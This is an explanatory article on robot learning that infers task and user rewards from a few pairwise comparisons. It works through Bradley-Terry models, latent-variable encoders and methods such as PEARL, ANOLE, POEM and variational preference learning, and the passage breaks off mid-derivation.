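# Inferring Task and User Rewards from a Few Comparisons with Latent Variables

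## What must the robot infer, and why does one reward function for everyone fail?

Latent-variable reward inference is a family of robot-learning methods for inferring what a robot should do from very few comparisons. In each comparison, a person sees two robot behaviours and picks the better one. When the robot faces a new task or user, a neural network called the encoder turns a handful of these comparisons into a short vector, z, which adjusts a reward model shared by all tasks and users. The approach combines two older lines of work, learning rewards from human judgments and meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related problems so that it can learn a new one quickly.

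### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a robot is in some state s at each moment (the positions of its joints, the cup and the table) and takes an action. A policy, usually a neural network, selects the actions. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A reward function r gives each state a number, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward along its trajectories.

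Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives the example of opening a door. A reward given only when the door is open leaves the robot with almost nothing to learn from before then. A more informative reward has to combine the door's angle and the distance to the handle into a single number, and if the designer weights them badly, the robot will learn behaviour that scores well but does the wrong thing.

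People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to train a policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and picked the better clip. One network learned a reward function from their answers while a second, the policy, learned to maximise that reward. Training on a set of simulated robot tasks used 700 human answers per task, and the experiments with people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

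The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, and r(A) is the reward summed over clip A. If the two clips have equal reward, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 88% if A's reward is higher by 2, and to 98% if it is higher by 4. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the model means choosing the r that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible.

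The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 100 and 50 fit an answer exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0 (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*). The formula also allows for mistakes by giving the worse clip some chance of being chosen. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

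According to Hejna and Sadigh, methods that learn flexible reward functions needed thousands to tens of thousands of comparisons, and one of them, PEBBLE, used 25,000 to learn to open a drawer in simulation. No single user will supply that many, so the obvious remedy is to pool answers from many people and fit one reward function to all of them.

### Two kinds of user and a cup

Suppose a robot carries a full cup across a kitchen. Behaviour A is fast, and behaviour B is slow and careful. Half the users want speed, so their reward difference r(A) − r(B) is 2. The other half want care, so their difference is −2. Speed users therefore choose A 88% of the time, and care users choose it 12% of the time.

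In the pooled data, A wins 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 50% of comparisons. If d is the reward difference the model learns between the two behaviours, its average loss is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), which is smallest at d = 0. So the fitted reward function gives the two behaviours equal reward, although every user has a clear preference. More data will not help, because it only makes the estimate of d = 0 more precise.

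An uneven population produces a different failure. If 80% of users prefer speed, A wins about 73% of the pooled comparisons and the learned reward difference is about 1. That looks like a mild preference for speed, but a policy that maximizes reward always takes the higher-scoring option, so the robot hurries for everyone, including the 20% who wanted care. Poddar and colleagues saw both failures in simulation. Their pooled model averaged over groups that wanted different things, and when one group formed a majority, the model converged on that group's preferences.

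Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled answers ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The result applies to any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the identity of the person answering. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a reward function that can take any shape, so this ranking does not come from a small sample or a weak network.

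Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Comparisons record which answer a user prefers but not how much the choice matters to them, so training on everyone's pooled comparisons steers the chatbot away from the topic. This helps the majority slightly and greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

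In *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements*, Hostettler (2024) showed 930 people videos of a robot arm and asked which of two movements they preferred. They split almost evenly between slow and fast movement, which suggests that the even split in the cup example is realistic. Smooth movement, however, clearly beat nervous movement in every demographic group. A robot will have to ask people how fast to move, because demographics did not predict that preference well. In the study, 57% of men preferred fast movement and 57% of women preferred slow, and a statistical model using age, gender, location, education and experience predicted only 60% of the choices about speed.

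Each participant in the survey judged speed only once, so a near-even split could mean that half of them want speed and half want care, or that nobody minds either way. Repeated answers from the same person can distinguish these cases. With the cup numbers, a user with a preference gives the same answer twice with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, while an indifferent user does so only half the time. Because the evidence for different kinds of user lies in how each person's answers correlate, the training data must record which answers came from the same person.

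### Updating on an answer by hand

The repair is to give the reward function a second input. In place of r(s), the shared reward model computes r(s, z), where z is a latent variable: an unobserved quantity standing for whatever differs between users. The Bradley-Terry formula stays as it was, with z held fixed:

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

One network can now represent both users who prefer speed and users who prefer care. The robot must still infer which value of z fits the current user.

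For the cup, z has two values, and Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. Before any comparison the probability of "speed user" is 0.5. This is the prior. The user then prefers A. A speed user does that with probability 0.88 and a care user with probability 0.12, so the updated probability, the posterior, is

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second answer for A raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98. The table also gives the predicted chance that the user picks A next time, which is the average of 0.88 and 0.12 weighted by the posterior.

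| Answers so far | Probability of "speed user" | Chance of choosing A next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| A, A | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| A, A, B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| smooth over jerky, any number of times | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "speed user" to the probability of "care user". Each answer for A adds 2 and each answer for B subtracts 2, so a contradictory answer cancels one earlier answer and the order of the answers doesn't matter.

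The last row is a pair on which both types agree. Suppose everyone prefers a smooth carry to a jerky one by the same margin. Both types then give the expected answer with the same probability, the two likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, and the posterior stays at the prior however often the robot asks. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use the term conflicting pair for two options that different reward functions would rank in opposite orders. In the cup example all the information about z comes from such a pair. (Strictly, two types could agree on the order and differ in how firmly they hold it, and then an answer would move the posterior a little.)

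Some robot methods go no further than a short list of user types. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort users of simulated walking robots into a fixed number of clusters, each with its own reward model. Users label single clips as good or bad. To place a user, the researchers multiply each cluster's prior by the probability it assigns to that user's labels, then normalize, which is the cup calculation with more types. They keep the list short because regulation requires a maker of powered exoskeletons to validate every policy it ships, which is feasible for a handful of policies but not for one per customer.

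### From the hand calculation to an encoder

The cup calculation relied on two things a robot designer rarely has. It assumed that there are exactly two types of user, and that the reward function of each is already on file. In practice people vary by degrees and along several dimensions, so most of the methods covered here let z be a vector of real numbers and leave its meaning open. The posterior given a context set C, meaning the few comparisons that a new user has answered, then has the form

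p(z | C) ∝ p(z) × σ(r(A₁, z) − r(B₁, z)) × σ(r(A₂, z) − r(B₂, z)) × …

where A₁ is the option the user preferred in the first pair, and so on. The right-hand side is easy to compute for any single z. Turning it into a probability distribution requires an integral over all possible z, and when r is a neural network that integral has no closed form.

The usual approximations either draw samples from the posterior step by step or fit a simple distribution to it by optimization. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) note in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* that both must start over for every new dataset, which here would mean for every new user and after every answer. Amortized inference avoids this by training one network on many datasets to map a whole dataset directly to an approximate posterior. After training, each inference takes a single forward pass. *Context-Adaptive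 Inference* (2026), a review of such methods, describes this as spreading the computation over the training phase. In reward learning, the network is the encoder, which takes in comparisons and outputs either a single z or the mean and variance of a distribution over z. Since the order of the answers doesn't affect the true posterior, Mittal and colleagues recommend architectures whose output doesn't depend on it either.

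Amortized inference gives up some accuracy for speed. Among the tests that Mittal and colleagues ran, the one most similar to learning from comparisons is a two-way classification problem with 100 inputs. Optimizing from scratch for each dataset reached 70.3% accuracy, the best amortized network reached 68.7%, and some other architectures reached 61% or less. How well an encoder approximates Bayes' rule depends on its design and on whether a new user resembles those in its training data.

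How does anyone train an encoder when nobody knows the right z for any user? The trick is to score it by what its z makes possible. Kobalczyk and colleagues set out the loop plainly:

1. Pick one user at random from the training data.
2. Split that user's comparisons into a context set and a separate group of held-out comparisons.
3. Pass the context set through the encoder to get z.
4. Use r(s, z) to predict the held-out answers, and adjust the encoder and the reward model together to make the true answers more probable.

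Repeating this over many users or tasks is meta-training. *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference For Prediction* (2018) gives the general version, in which training scores an inference network by the probability it assigns to held-out data from the same task. Holding comparisons back matters because an encoder scored on the answers it was given could do well by copying them into z. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which personalizes language models, likewise keeps the context and held-out comparisons separate. It is equally important that both sets come from the same person. If the held-out answers came from a random stranger, the context set would carry no information about them, and training would not teach the encoder to produce anything useful. Training uses no labels such as "speed user", so z captures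 that distinction only if it helps predict the next answer.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tried the loop on a problem nearly as simple as the cup. Two equally common types of simulated user choose between numbers from 0 to 1. Both types prefer the larger number below 0.5, but above 0.5 the reward keeps rising for one type and falls for the other. A pooled Bradley-Terry model learned a flat reward above 0.5, as expected from the cup arithmetic. The model with an encoder predicted 75% of held-out answers correctly with no context, which is the best any model could do without knowing the user's type. It reached 80% after one comparison, 88% after three, 94% after five and 97% after ten. Accuracy rose more slowly than in the cup table, even though these users never make mistakes, partly because the pairs were random and many did not separate the types.

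A method can also use earlier data without an encoder. Hejna and Sadigh, for instance, take a few optimization steps on the reward model's weights with each new batch of answers. Variational preference learning, from Poddar and colleagues, uses an encoder that outputs a full distribution over z.

### New tasks and new users

So far z has stood for a person, but it can also stand for a task. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalized robot manipulation, distinguishes a task from a preference, which is independent of the task goal and constrains how the robot reaches it. If the task is "put the mug on the table", a user might prefer that the robot turn the handle outward or keep clear of one part of the table. Li and colleagues found that current robot policies struggle to follow preferences given in words unless they have been trained on demonstrations of those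 preferences.

The mathematics is the same for a new task and a new user. Each involves an unknown reward function, a prior over z and a context set. However, the data available for meta-training are very different in the two cases.

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies new tasks in a fixed environment where only the reward function changes. During meta-training the designer knows each task's reward function, so a program called a simulated oracle can label any pair of trajectories by checking which one scores higher. These labels take almost no effort to produce, and only the new task has to be learned from a few comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh generate their training comparisons in the same way. If the old reward functions are missing but the old policies are available, they suggest labelling comparisons for the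 door task, for example, by counting behaviour from the door policy as better than behaviour from any other policy.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every user has a true reward function that nobody observes. The designer has only a limited number of answers to comparisons, some of them wrong, and can test an inferred reward only by checking whether it predicts further answers from the same person. Anonymous crowd data also lacks a record of who gave which answer. Variational preference learning needs that record for training, but Kalra and colleagues designed their method to work without it.

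The contrast is less clear in laboratory work, because many "users" in published experiments are also simulated oracles, with reward functions that the experimenters wrote. A method that used only comparisons grouped by user during meta-training could run the same procedure on answers from real people, but a method that used the reward values themselves has no direct counterpart for people, because nobody can look up a person's reward values.

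## How is a new task inferred in meta-reinforcement learning, and can comparisons replace rewards?

Inferring a task from comparisons is modeled on an older method that infers it from rewards. The older method belongs to meta-reinforcement learning, which *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) divides into meta-training and meta-testing. In meta-testing, the agent gets a new task from the same family as the training tasks and is scored on how well it performs after a little experience with that task.

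Their survey starts with two early kinds of method. Gradient-based methods such as MAML adapt by taking optimization steps on network weights. Memory-based methods such as RL² feed the agent's experience into a recurrent network, whose internal state carries what it has learned about the task. PEARL ("probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL") also feeds experience into a network, but this network outputs an explicit distribution over z. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues introduced PEARL in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) to make meta-training more efficient and to let the agent account for its uncertainty about the task.

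### From rewards to a task vector

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, must run at a target speed it isn't told. Its reward at each step is minus the gap between its speed and the target. It runs at 1 metre per second and receives −0.5, so the target is either 0.5 or 1.5. Then it runs at 1.2 metres per second and receives −0.3, so the target is either 0.9 or 1.5. Only 1.5 fits both rewards, so two steps identify the target.

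PEARL learns to make this kind of inference from data. Its context consists of transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The encoder reads every transition separately and outputs a Gaussian (a bell curve) over z, with its own mean and variance. The posterior is the product of these Gaussians:

q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(z | c₁) × Ψ(z | c₂) × … × Ψ(z | c_N)

A product of Gaussians is another Gaussian. Its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, is the sum of the original precisions, and its mean is the average of the original means weighted by precision. Suppose z has one dimension and two transitions give means of 1 and 2, with variances of 0.5 and 0.25. The precisions are 2 and 4, which add to 6. The combined variance is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the combined mean is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 6, or about 1.67.

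Each extra transition narrows the distribution. Rakelly and colleagues chose a permutation-invariant design because a collection of transitions describes the task equally well in any order, as with the answers in the cup example. The design is still an approximation, because the cheetah's first reward fits two separate speeds and a single Gaussian has only one peak.

PEARL has no reward model. Instead, z goes into the two networks of an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, π(a | s, z). The critic, Q(s, a, z), predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training reduces the critic's error on recorded transitions:

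[Q(s, a, z) − (r + V(s′, z))]²

Here r is the reward the agent received and V(s′, z) is the estimated future reward from the next state. A critic without the target speed cannot predict the cheetah's rewards well, so training the encoder to reduce this error leads it to put the target speed into z. Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to reconstruct states and rewards, or to maximize the actor's reward, but using the critic's error worked better than either.

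To this error PEARL adds the KL term, multiplied by a weight β. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and for a posterior with mean μ and variance σ² the penalty in each dimension is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when the posterior equals the prior and 1.87 for the posterior worked out above. Training therefore moves the posterior away from the prior only where doing so improves the critic's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. That limits how much z can store about each training task, which reduces overfitting.

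PEARL needs less data largely because it reuses old experience. The earlier methods mostly needed fresh experience from the current policy for every update. PEARL trains the actor and critic on data from the whole replay buffer, which stores all past transitions. It gives the encoder only recent transitions, because at test time the encoder's context will come from the robot's current behaviour. When Rakelly and colleagues drew the encoder's context from the whole buffer instead, performance fell significantly.

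On a new task, the agent has no context, so it draws a z from the prior and acts on it for a whole episode. It adds the resulting transitions to the context, computes the posterior, draws a new z from that, and repeats. Each z is a guess about the task, which the agent tests by acting as if it were true. In one experiment, a simulated point robot had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it was close. PEARL began to adapt after about five trajectories. A version whose encoder output a single z instead of a distribution failed to solve the task, because it could not act on one guess for an episode and then try a different one.

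The main benchmark covered six families of locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Half-cheetah, ant and humanoid robots had to infer a direction, speed or goal location, and a walker had to adapt to changes in its own physical parameters. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples in meta-training than earlier methods, and its final performance was 50 to 100% better in five of the six families. Rakelly and colleagues measured final performance after the agent had collected two trajectories of 200 steps each on the new task, so the encoder had 400 rewards from which to infer the task.

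### When the new task supplies only comparisons

A person cannot give a robot 400 numerical rewards, but might well compare a few pairs of clips. Suppose the person watches the half-cheetah run at 1 metre per second and then at 2, and prefers the faster clip. If people prefer the speed closer to the target, the target is above 1.5 metres per second. The comparison narrows the range of possible targets without identifying the exact speed, and a mistaken answer would rule out the part of the range that contains the target.

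Ren and colleagues studied this problem with a method called ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy OracLE). It trains on tasks with known rewards, then must adapt to a new task using at most ten comparisons.

They first tried the obvious approach of keeping PEARL and changing its encoder's input. In this baseline the encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step. It takes a pair of trajectories, with the preferred one first, and outputs a Gaussian over z, as before. A simulated oracle sorts the pairs during meta-training. On the new task, the agent asks for comparisons of randomly chosen pairs from its stored experience and updates the posterior after each answer. A second version of the baseline trains the encoder with 20% of the answers deliberately wrong, so that it can learn to handle mistakes.

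During meta-training, ANOLE gives each task its own five-dimensional Gaussian over z and learns the means and variances directly as parameters, without an encoder. A KL term keeps these Gaussians near a standard Gaussian, and the policy and critic take z as an input, as in PEARL. Another network, the preference predictor, learns to predict which of two trajectories the oracle would choose on the task that z represents. It is a reward model shared across tasks, which gives each state-action pair a score g(s, a; z), adds up the scores over each clip and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula.

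Inference on a new task then works by elimination:

1. Draw a pool of candidate z values from the Gaussians of the training tasks.
2. Choose a pair of trajectories and ask the person which is better.
3. For every candidate, check whether the predictor would have given the same answer, and add one to that candidate's mismatch count if not.
4. After ten answers, take the candidate with the fewest mismatches and run the policy with that z.

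This is close to the Bayesian calculation for the cup, but with a pool of candidates instead of the two user types. Suppose each answer is independently wrong with probability 0.2. The ten answers then have probability 0.2^e × 0.8^(10−e) under a candidate with e mismatches, so each extra mismatch divides this probability by four. If all candidates were equally likely at the start, the one with the fewest mismatches is the most probable.

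The count loses some information because ANOLE uses only whether the predictor's probability is above or below 50%. Contradicting a 51% prediction therefore counts against a candidate as much as contradicting a 99% one, whereas under Bayes' rule the second would count much more.

### Asking questions when some answers are wrong

If every answer were right, the best strategy would be a binary search. Each question would halve the remaining candidates, so ten questions could pick out one candidate from 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But a single wrong answer makes the search fail, because it permanently eliminates the right candidate.

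Ren and colleagues noticed that the problem matches the Rényi-Ulam game, in which one player thinks of an object and the other has to identify it with yes-or-no questions, knowing that a certain share of the answers may be false. Elwyn Berlekamp studied a version of the game in the 1960s as a problem of communicating over noisy channels. ANOLE uses a measure of uncertainty from that work, now called Berlekamp's volume.

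The volume of a candidate is the number of ways in which the remaining answers could turn out if that candidate is the true one and the total number of errors stays within a fixed allowance. With K questions in all, an allowance of K_E errors, k answers received and e mismatches so far, it is

C(K − k, 0) + C(K − k, 1) + … + C(K − k, K_E − e)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. A candidate with more than K_E mismatches has a volume of zero.

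ANOLE asks K = 10 questions and allows for up to K_E = 2 wrong answers. Before the first question, a candidate's volume is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, because there is one way for all ten answers to be right, ten ways for one to be wrong, and 45 ways for two to be wrong. After the first answer, nine questions remain. If the answer agrees with the candidate, two errors are still allowed and the volume is 1 + 9 + 36 = 46. If it disagrees, only one more error is allowed and the volume is 1 + 9 = 10.

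| Answers received | Volume with no mismatches | Volume with one mismatch | Volume with two mismatches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 56 | – | – |
| 1 | 46 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 37 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two possible volumes after an answer always add up to the volume before it, as 46 and 10 add up to 56. Ren and colleagues prove this and call it a conservation law. It holds only if e includes the latest answer. Their proof uses the right count, but the formula in their main text has an index that is one too low, so e stops at the previous answer. With that index, the candidate would have a volume of 46 whichever answer came back, and the two volumes would add up to 92 instead of 56.

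Since the law holds for each candidate, it also holds for the whole pool. A question divides the pool's total volume into two parts, and the answer determines which part remains. The person might give either answer, so ANOLE looks for the question whose larger part is as small as possible. At best, that part is half the total. Ten questions therefore can't guarantee reducing a total above 1,024 to 1, the point at which only one candidate is still within the error allowance. At 56 per candidate, this limits the pool to 18 candidates (1,024 / 56, rounded down).

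Allowing for two errors reduces the pool from 1,024 candidates to 18, while allowing for one would leave 93. For a task such as "run in this direction", 18 candidates may well be enough. If they were directions drawn uniformly at random from the full circle, the nearest would be about 9 degrees from the target on average.

Allowing for mistaken answers affects the choice of questions from the second one onwards. Say the first question split the 18 candidates evenly. Nine now have no mismatches and a volume of 46 each, while nine have one mismatch and a volume of 10 each, for a total volume of 504. A plain binary search would discard the second nine and try to split the first nine 5 to 4. ANOLE counts all 18. On the best possible second question, five of the candidates with no mismatches and three of those with one mismatch predict one answer, and the other ten predict the opposite. The total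 volume then falls to 254 or 250, depending on the answer. If the first answer was a mistake, the true candidate is still in the search, with a lower weight.

In practice, ANOLE picks the best of 100 random pairs of trajectories from stored experience, so its questions rarely split the candidates perfectly. The guarantee allows a fixed number of errors, and the preference predictor's mistakes count toward that limit along with the person's. A fixed limit also does not quite fit the main experiments, in which each answer was wrong with probability 0.2. At that rate, ten answers contain more than two errors about 32% of the time. The guarantee then no longer holds, although the true candidate may still have the fewest mismatches.

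Other methods choose questions directly by information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about z. The volume rule serves a similar purpose but needs only the allowance for errors, not a probability for each answer.

### What ANOLE's experiments found

Ren and colleagues tested the methods on six families of MuJoCo tasks. In two families, simulated half-cheetahs and ants had to infer whether to run forwards or backwards. In the others, ants had to infer a direction or a goal location, and half-cheetahs and walkers had to infer a speed. A simulated oracle answered the comparisons and was wrong 20% of the time. Every method had ten comparisons, and the results are averages over eight training runs.

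ANOLE did best, clearly beating two simpler versions of itself that used the same training but chose questions differently. One used a greedy binary search that ignored every candidate with a mismatch, and the other asked about random pairs. Even the random version beat both PEARL baselines, so scoring candidates with a predictor was enough to outperform the encoder without choosing questions carefully.

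Greedy search did as well as ANOLE when the oracle made no mistakes, but fell further behind as the share of wrong answers rose. This is good evidence that Berlekamp's volume helps specifically with errors, though ANOLE also did worse when the oracle made mistakes.

How much the volume rule helps with real people depends on the kind of errors they make. Ren and colleagues also tried an oracle whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry pattern, with many on close calls and few on obvious ones. Most of the pairs were easy to tell apart, so errors were rare, and ANOLE, greedy search and random questions all performed about equally. The volume rule helps when people make mistakes on easy questions, for example by misreading the screen.

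In a small human test, a participant saw trajectories as paths on a flat plot, with an arrow showing the goal, and picked the path that fitted the arrow better. The test covered three tasks, each with 20 runs of ten comparisons. The participant was wrong 6.2% of the time, and ANOLE scored better than it had with the 20% oracle. At that error rate, only about 2% of runs would contain more than two mistakes, so allowing for two was generous.

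The result shows that a person can take the oracle's place, but not much more. The participant was following an assigned goal, so the experiment did not test personal preferences. Two of the three tasks required inferring only whether to run forwards or backwards. With two options, the majority of ten relevant answers would be wrong or tied only about 3% of the time, even if each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong. Ren and colleagues reported human results only for ANOLE, so it is unknown whether greedy search or random questions would have worked as well with this participant.

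### Why did the encoder lose, and was it a fair test?

Ren and colleagues suggest that the encoder could not effectively extract task information from yes-or-no answers. They also cite earlier findings that such inference networks do badly when rewards are sparse. Comparisons provide even sparser feedback, with only one answer for two whole trajectories.

The two methods also learn different things. ANOLE's predictor learns what someone with a known goal would choose. This is an ordinary supervised problem because training supplies the correct answer for any pair of trajectories. Inferring the goal from answers then requires only counting, with no learning, and additional answers are just as easy to include. The encoder must learn the inference itself, from long trajectories to z, and in PEARL its only training signal comes indirectly through the critic's error.

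Another advantage of ANOLE is that all its candidates come from the distributions of z used in training, so whichever one wins, the policy has trained on similar values. An encoder that misinterprets its context can output a z far from any in training, which makes the policy's behaviour unpredictable. Ren and colleagues restricted the candidate pool to avoid this.

The PEARL baseline was not strong, so these results don't show that encoders in general cannot infer tasks from comparisons. Ren and colleagues kept all of PEARL's settings, which its designers had chosen for rewards. Two of the six task families had no official settings, so they used those of similar tasks. The baseline also used random pairs as queries, so it should be judged against ANOLE with random queries. That version of ANOLE still did better, but it had a preference predictor trained directly on comparisons, and the description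 of the PEARL baseline mentions no such training for its encoder. A stronger baseline would have trained the encoder to predict held-out answers from the same task, as in the training loop from Kobalczyk and colleagues.

The PEARL baselines probably did poorly because of the change from rewards to comparisons, or because of the way the encoder trained on comparisons. The LSTM is probably not the main cause. Rakelly and colleagues tried a recurrent encoder in PEARL on the half-cheetah speed task, with rewards in the context, and it learned more slowly but reached about the same performance. Wrong answers do not explain the result either. Ren and colleagues tracked performance after each answer, both with the 20% error rate and with no errors, and concluded that the PEARL baselines could not effectively extract task information from comparisons.

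A more recent method shows that a learned encoder can do better. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to read comparisons as context and act on a new task without changing their weights. Training and testing used rewards only to generate the simulated answers. The researchers tested the transformers on a grid room with a hidden goal and on a Meta-World task where a simulated robot hand must reach an unknown point.

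The experiments used two kinds of comparison. In one, the simulated person compared two actions at every step. In the reaching task, the best method with this feedback beat a transformer trained with full rewards and examples of the best action. In the other, the person compared two whole trajectories, as in ANOLE. The transformers did worse with this feedback, but when the clips in the context were of low or medium quality, the best transformer still clearly outperformed the behaviour in them. It also did considerably better than a standard algorithm that learned each test task from scratch over 1,000 episodes.

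The version for whole trajectories closely resembles the shared reward model. A transformer takes in the comparison and outputs a reward for any state and action. This reward is conditioned on the context itself and replaces r(s, z). A second transformer uses these rewards to choose actions.

These results partly resolve the doubt about encoders, but they are not a like-for-like comparison with ANOLE. Step-by-step feedback is much richer, since the grid task lasts 100 steps and a single trajectory can therefore come with 100 answers. The simulated answers also favoured whichever action was better for reaching the goal in the long run. Few people could give such feedback for a robot arm. When whole trajectories are compared, the clips can contain hints about the task. In training for the reaching task, they came from policies that had reached 30% or 80% of the best possible performance, and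 a hand that moves most of the way to a target shows roughly where the target is. ANOLE's clips come from stored experience on earlier tasks, so it can learn about the new task only from the answers.

### Later work on inferring tasks from comparisons

POEM, the closest successor to ANOLE, also avoids feeding comparisons to an encoder (Xu and Zhu, 2025, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding*). It keeps an encoder for meta-training, where the encoder can process ordinary task data, but Xu and Zhu point out that the encoder cannot take in comparisons on a new task directly. POEM instead arranges the space of z values so that a comparison has a simple geometric meaning.

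POEM trains the encoder so that z for a task T is more similar to z for task T₁ than to z for task T₂ exactly when the best policy for T₁ does better on T than the best policy for T₂. If the tasks are target speeds, a robot trained to run at 2 metres per second does better on a target of 1.8 than one trained to run at 1, so z for 1.8 should be closer to z for 2 than to z for 1. Xu and Zhu prove that an encoder with this property exists. Other parts of the training objective train z to be useful for reconstructing the task's reward and selecting the right policy, and a KL term keeps the distribution of z close to a standard Gaussian.

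On a new task, POEM picks two candidate values of z and has the person compare the behaviours they produce. If the person prefers the first, POEM discards the candidates that are more similar to the second. Each pair therefore divides the candidates into two groups, and POEM chooses the pair that makes the larger group as small as possible. ANOLE uses the same worst-case principle, but with the volume of the candidates instead of their number.

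This also changes what the person sees. ANOLE shows random clips from its store and uses a separate predictor to interpret the answer, while POEM shows two attempts at plausible tasks and interprets the answer using the similarity between z values.

Xu and Zhu also prove that if the person makes no errors, the distribution of remaining candidates converges on the z of the new task, and their lower bound on its density at that point doubles with each answer. If the person makes errors, the bound eventually levels off as more questions are asked. The proof assumes that the encoder has the ordering property exactly and that the policy is optimal for every z, which no trained network will fully satisfy.

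Xu and Zhu tested POEM with up to ten comparisons on half-cheetah and ant tasks that vary in speed, humanoid tasks that vary in direction, and ML10, a Meta-World benchmark that trains on ten robot-arm skills and tests on others. They report a substantial improvement over the baselines. ML10 is the most interesting test for robotics because its new skills differ from the training skills by more than a single number, such as speed or direction.

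ANOLE uses rewards in meta-training, but Ren and colleagues also tested a version without them. They trained the policy using the predictor's scores g(s, a; z) as rewards, and the predictor learned only from comparisons on the training tasks. This version still significantly outperformed the PEARL baselines, which had the true rewards. It needed many comparisons, all from a simulated oracle. Dong and colleagues defend using comparisons on this scale by arguing that ordinary preference learning uses a similar number to learn just one task, and they suggest that language models could supply some of the answers.

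Candidate scoring can also succeed only if the pool contains a task close to the new one. ANOLE draws its pool from the training tasks, so it can find a new speed between two familiar ones, but it has no candidate for a skill unlike any it has practised. Using rewards instead of comparisons does not remove this limit. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the reward-based method MetaBFM on Meta-World. MetaBFM was close to perfect on six benchmarks that each vary a single skill, for example by moving the target. On ML45, it matched standard meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out ones.

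Hejna and Sadigh adapted the reward function for a new task and then trained a policy on it, because adapting a policy directly is hard to optimize. ANOLE instead chooses z and then runs the existing policy with no further training. This makes adaptation fast but limits the robot to behaviours the policy can already produce.

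## How does variational preference learning infer a user's reward?

Unlike ANOLE and POEM, variational preference learning (VPL) passes the new task's comparisons through an encoder. It trains the encoder more directly than the PEARL baseline did, by judging z on how well it helps a shared reward model predict the same person's answers. Training needs no known reward functions, so the answers can come from people. Poddar and colleagues adapted VPL from the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each data point into a distribution over a short vector and learns by reconstructing the data point from that vector. VPL compresses a user's comparisons and reconstructs which options the user chose.

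### The likelihood with z averaged out

VPL keeps the Bradley-Terry formula with z as a second input to the reward. Nobody observes z, so the probability of a user's answers is an average over all the values z could take, weighted by the prior:

p(y₁, …, y_N) = ∫ p(y₁ | z) × … × p(y_N | z) × p(z) dz

Here y₁ is the user's first answer, and each factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of one answer. Ideally, training would find the reward model that maximizes the logarithm of this quantity across all users.

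For the cup, the integral is a sum of two terms. The probability that a random user prefers A twice is 0.5 × 0.88² + 0.5 × 0.12², or 0.39. A pooled model that assigns A and B equal reward gives a probability of 0.25. Both models give 0.5 for a single answer, so a model with z has a higher likelihood only when the likelihood covers several answers from the same person.

This integral, like the one in the exact posterior, has no closed form when r is a neural network. If z has 8 dimensions, trying ten values per dimension would take 100 million evaluations for each user at every training step. Drawing random values of z from the prior takes less computation but is unreliable. When a user has given many answers, most draws fit them poorly and contribute almost nothing to the average, so the estimate depends on the few draws that happen to fit.

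### A lower bound that training can compute

The solution is to draw z from a distribution q(z) that concentrates on plausible values. In VPL, q is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs. The derivation has three steps and uses y for all the answers together.

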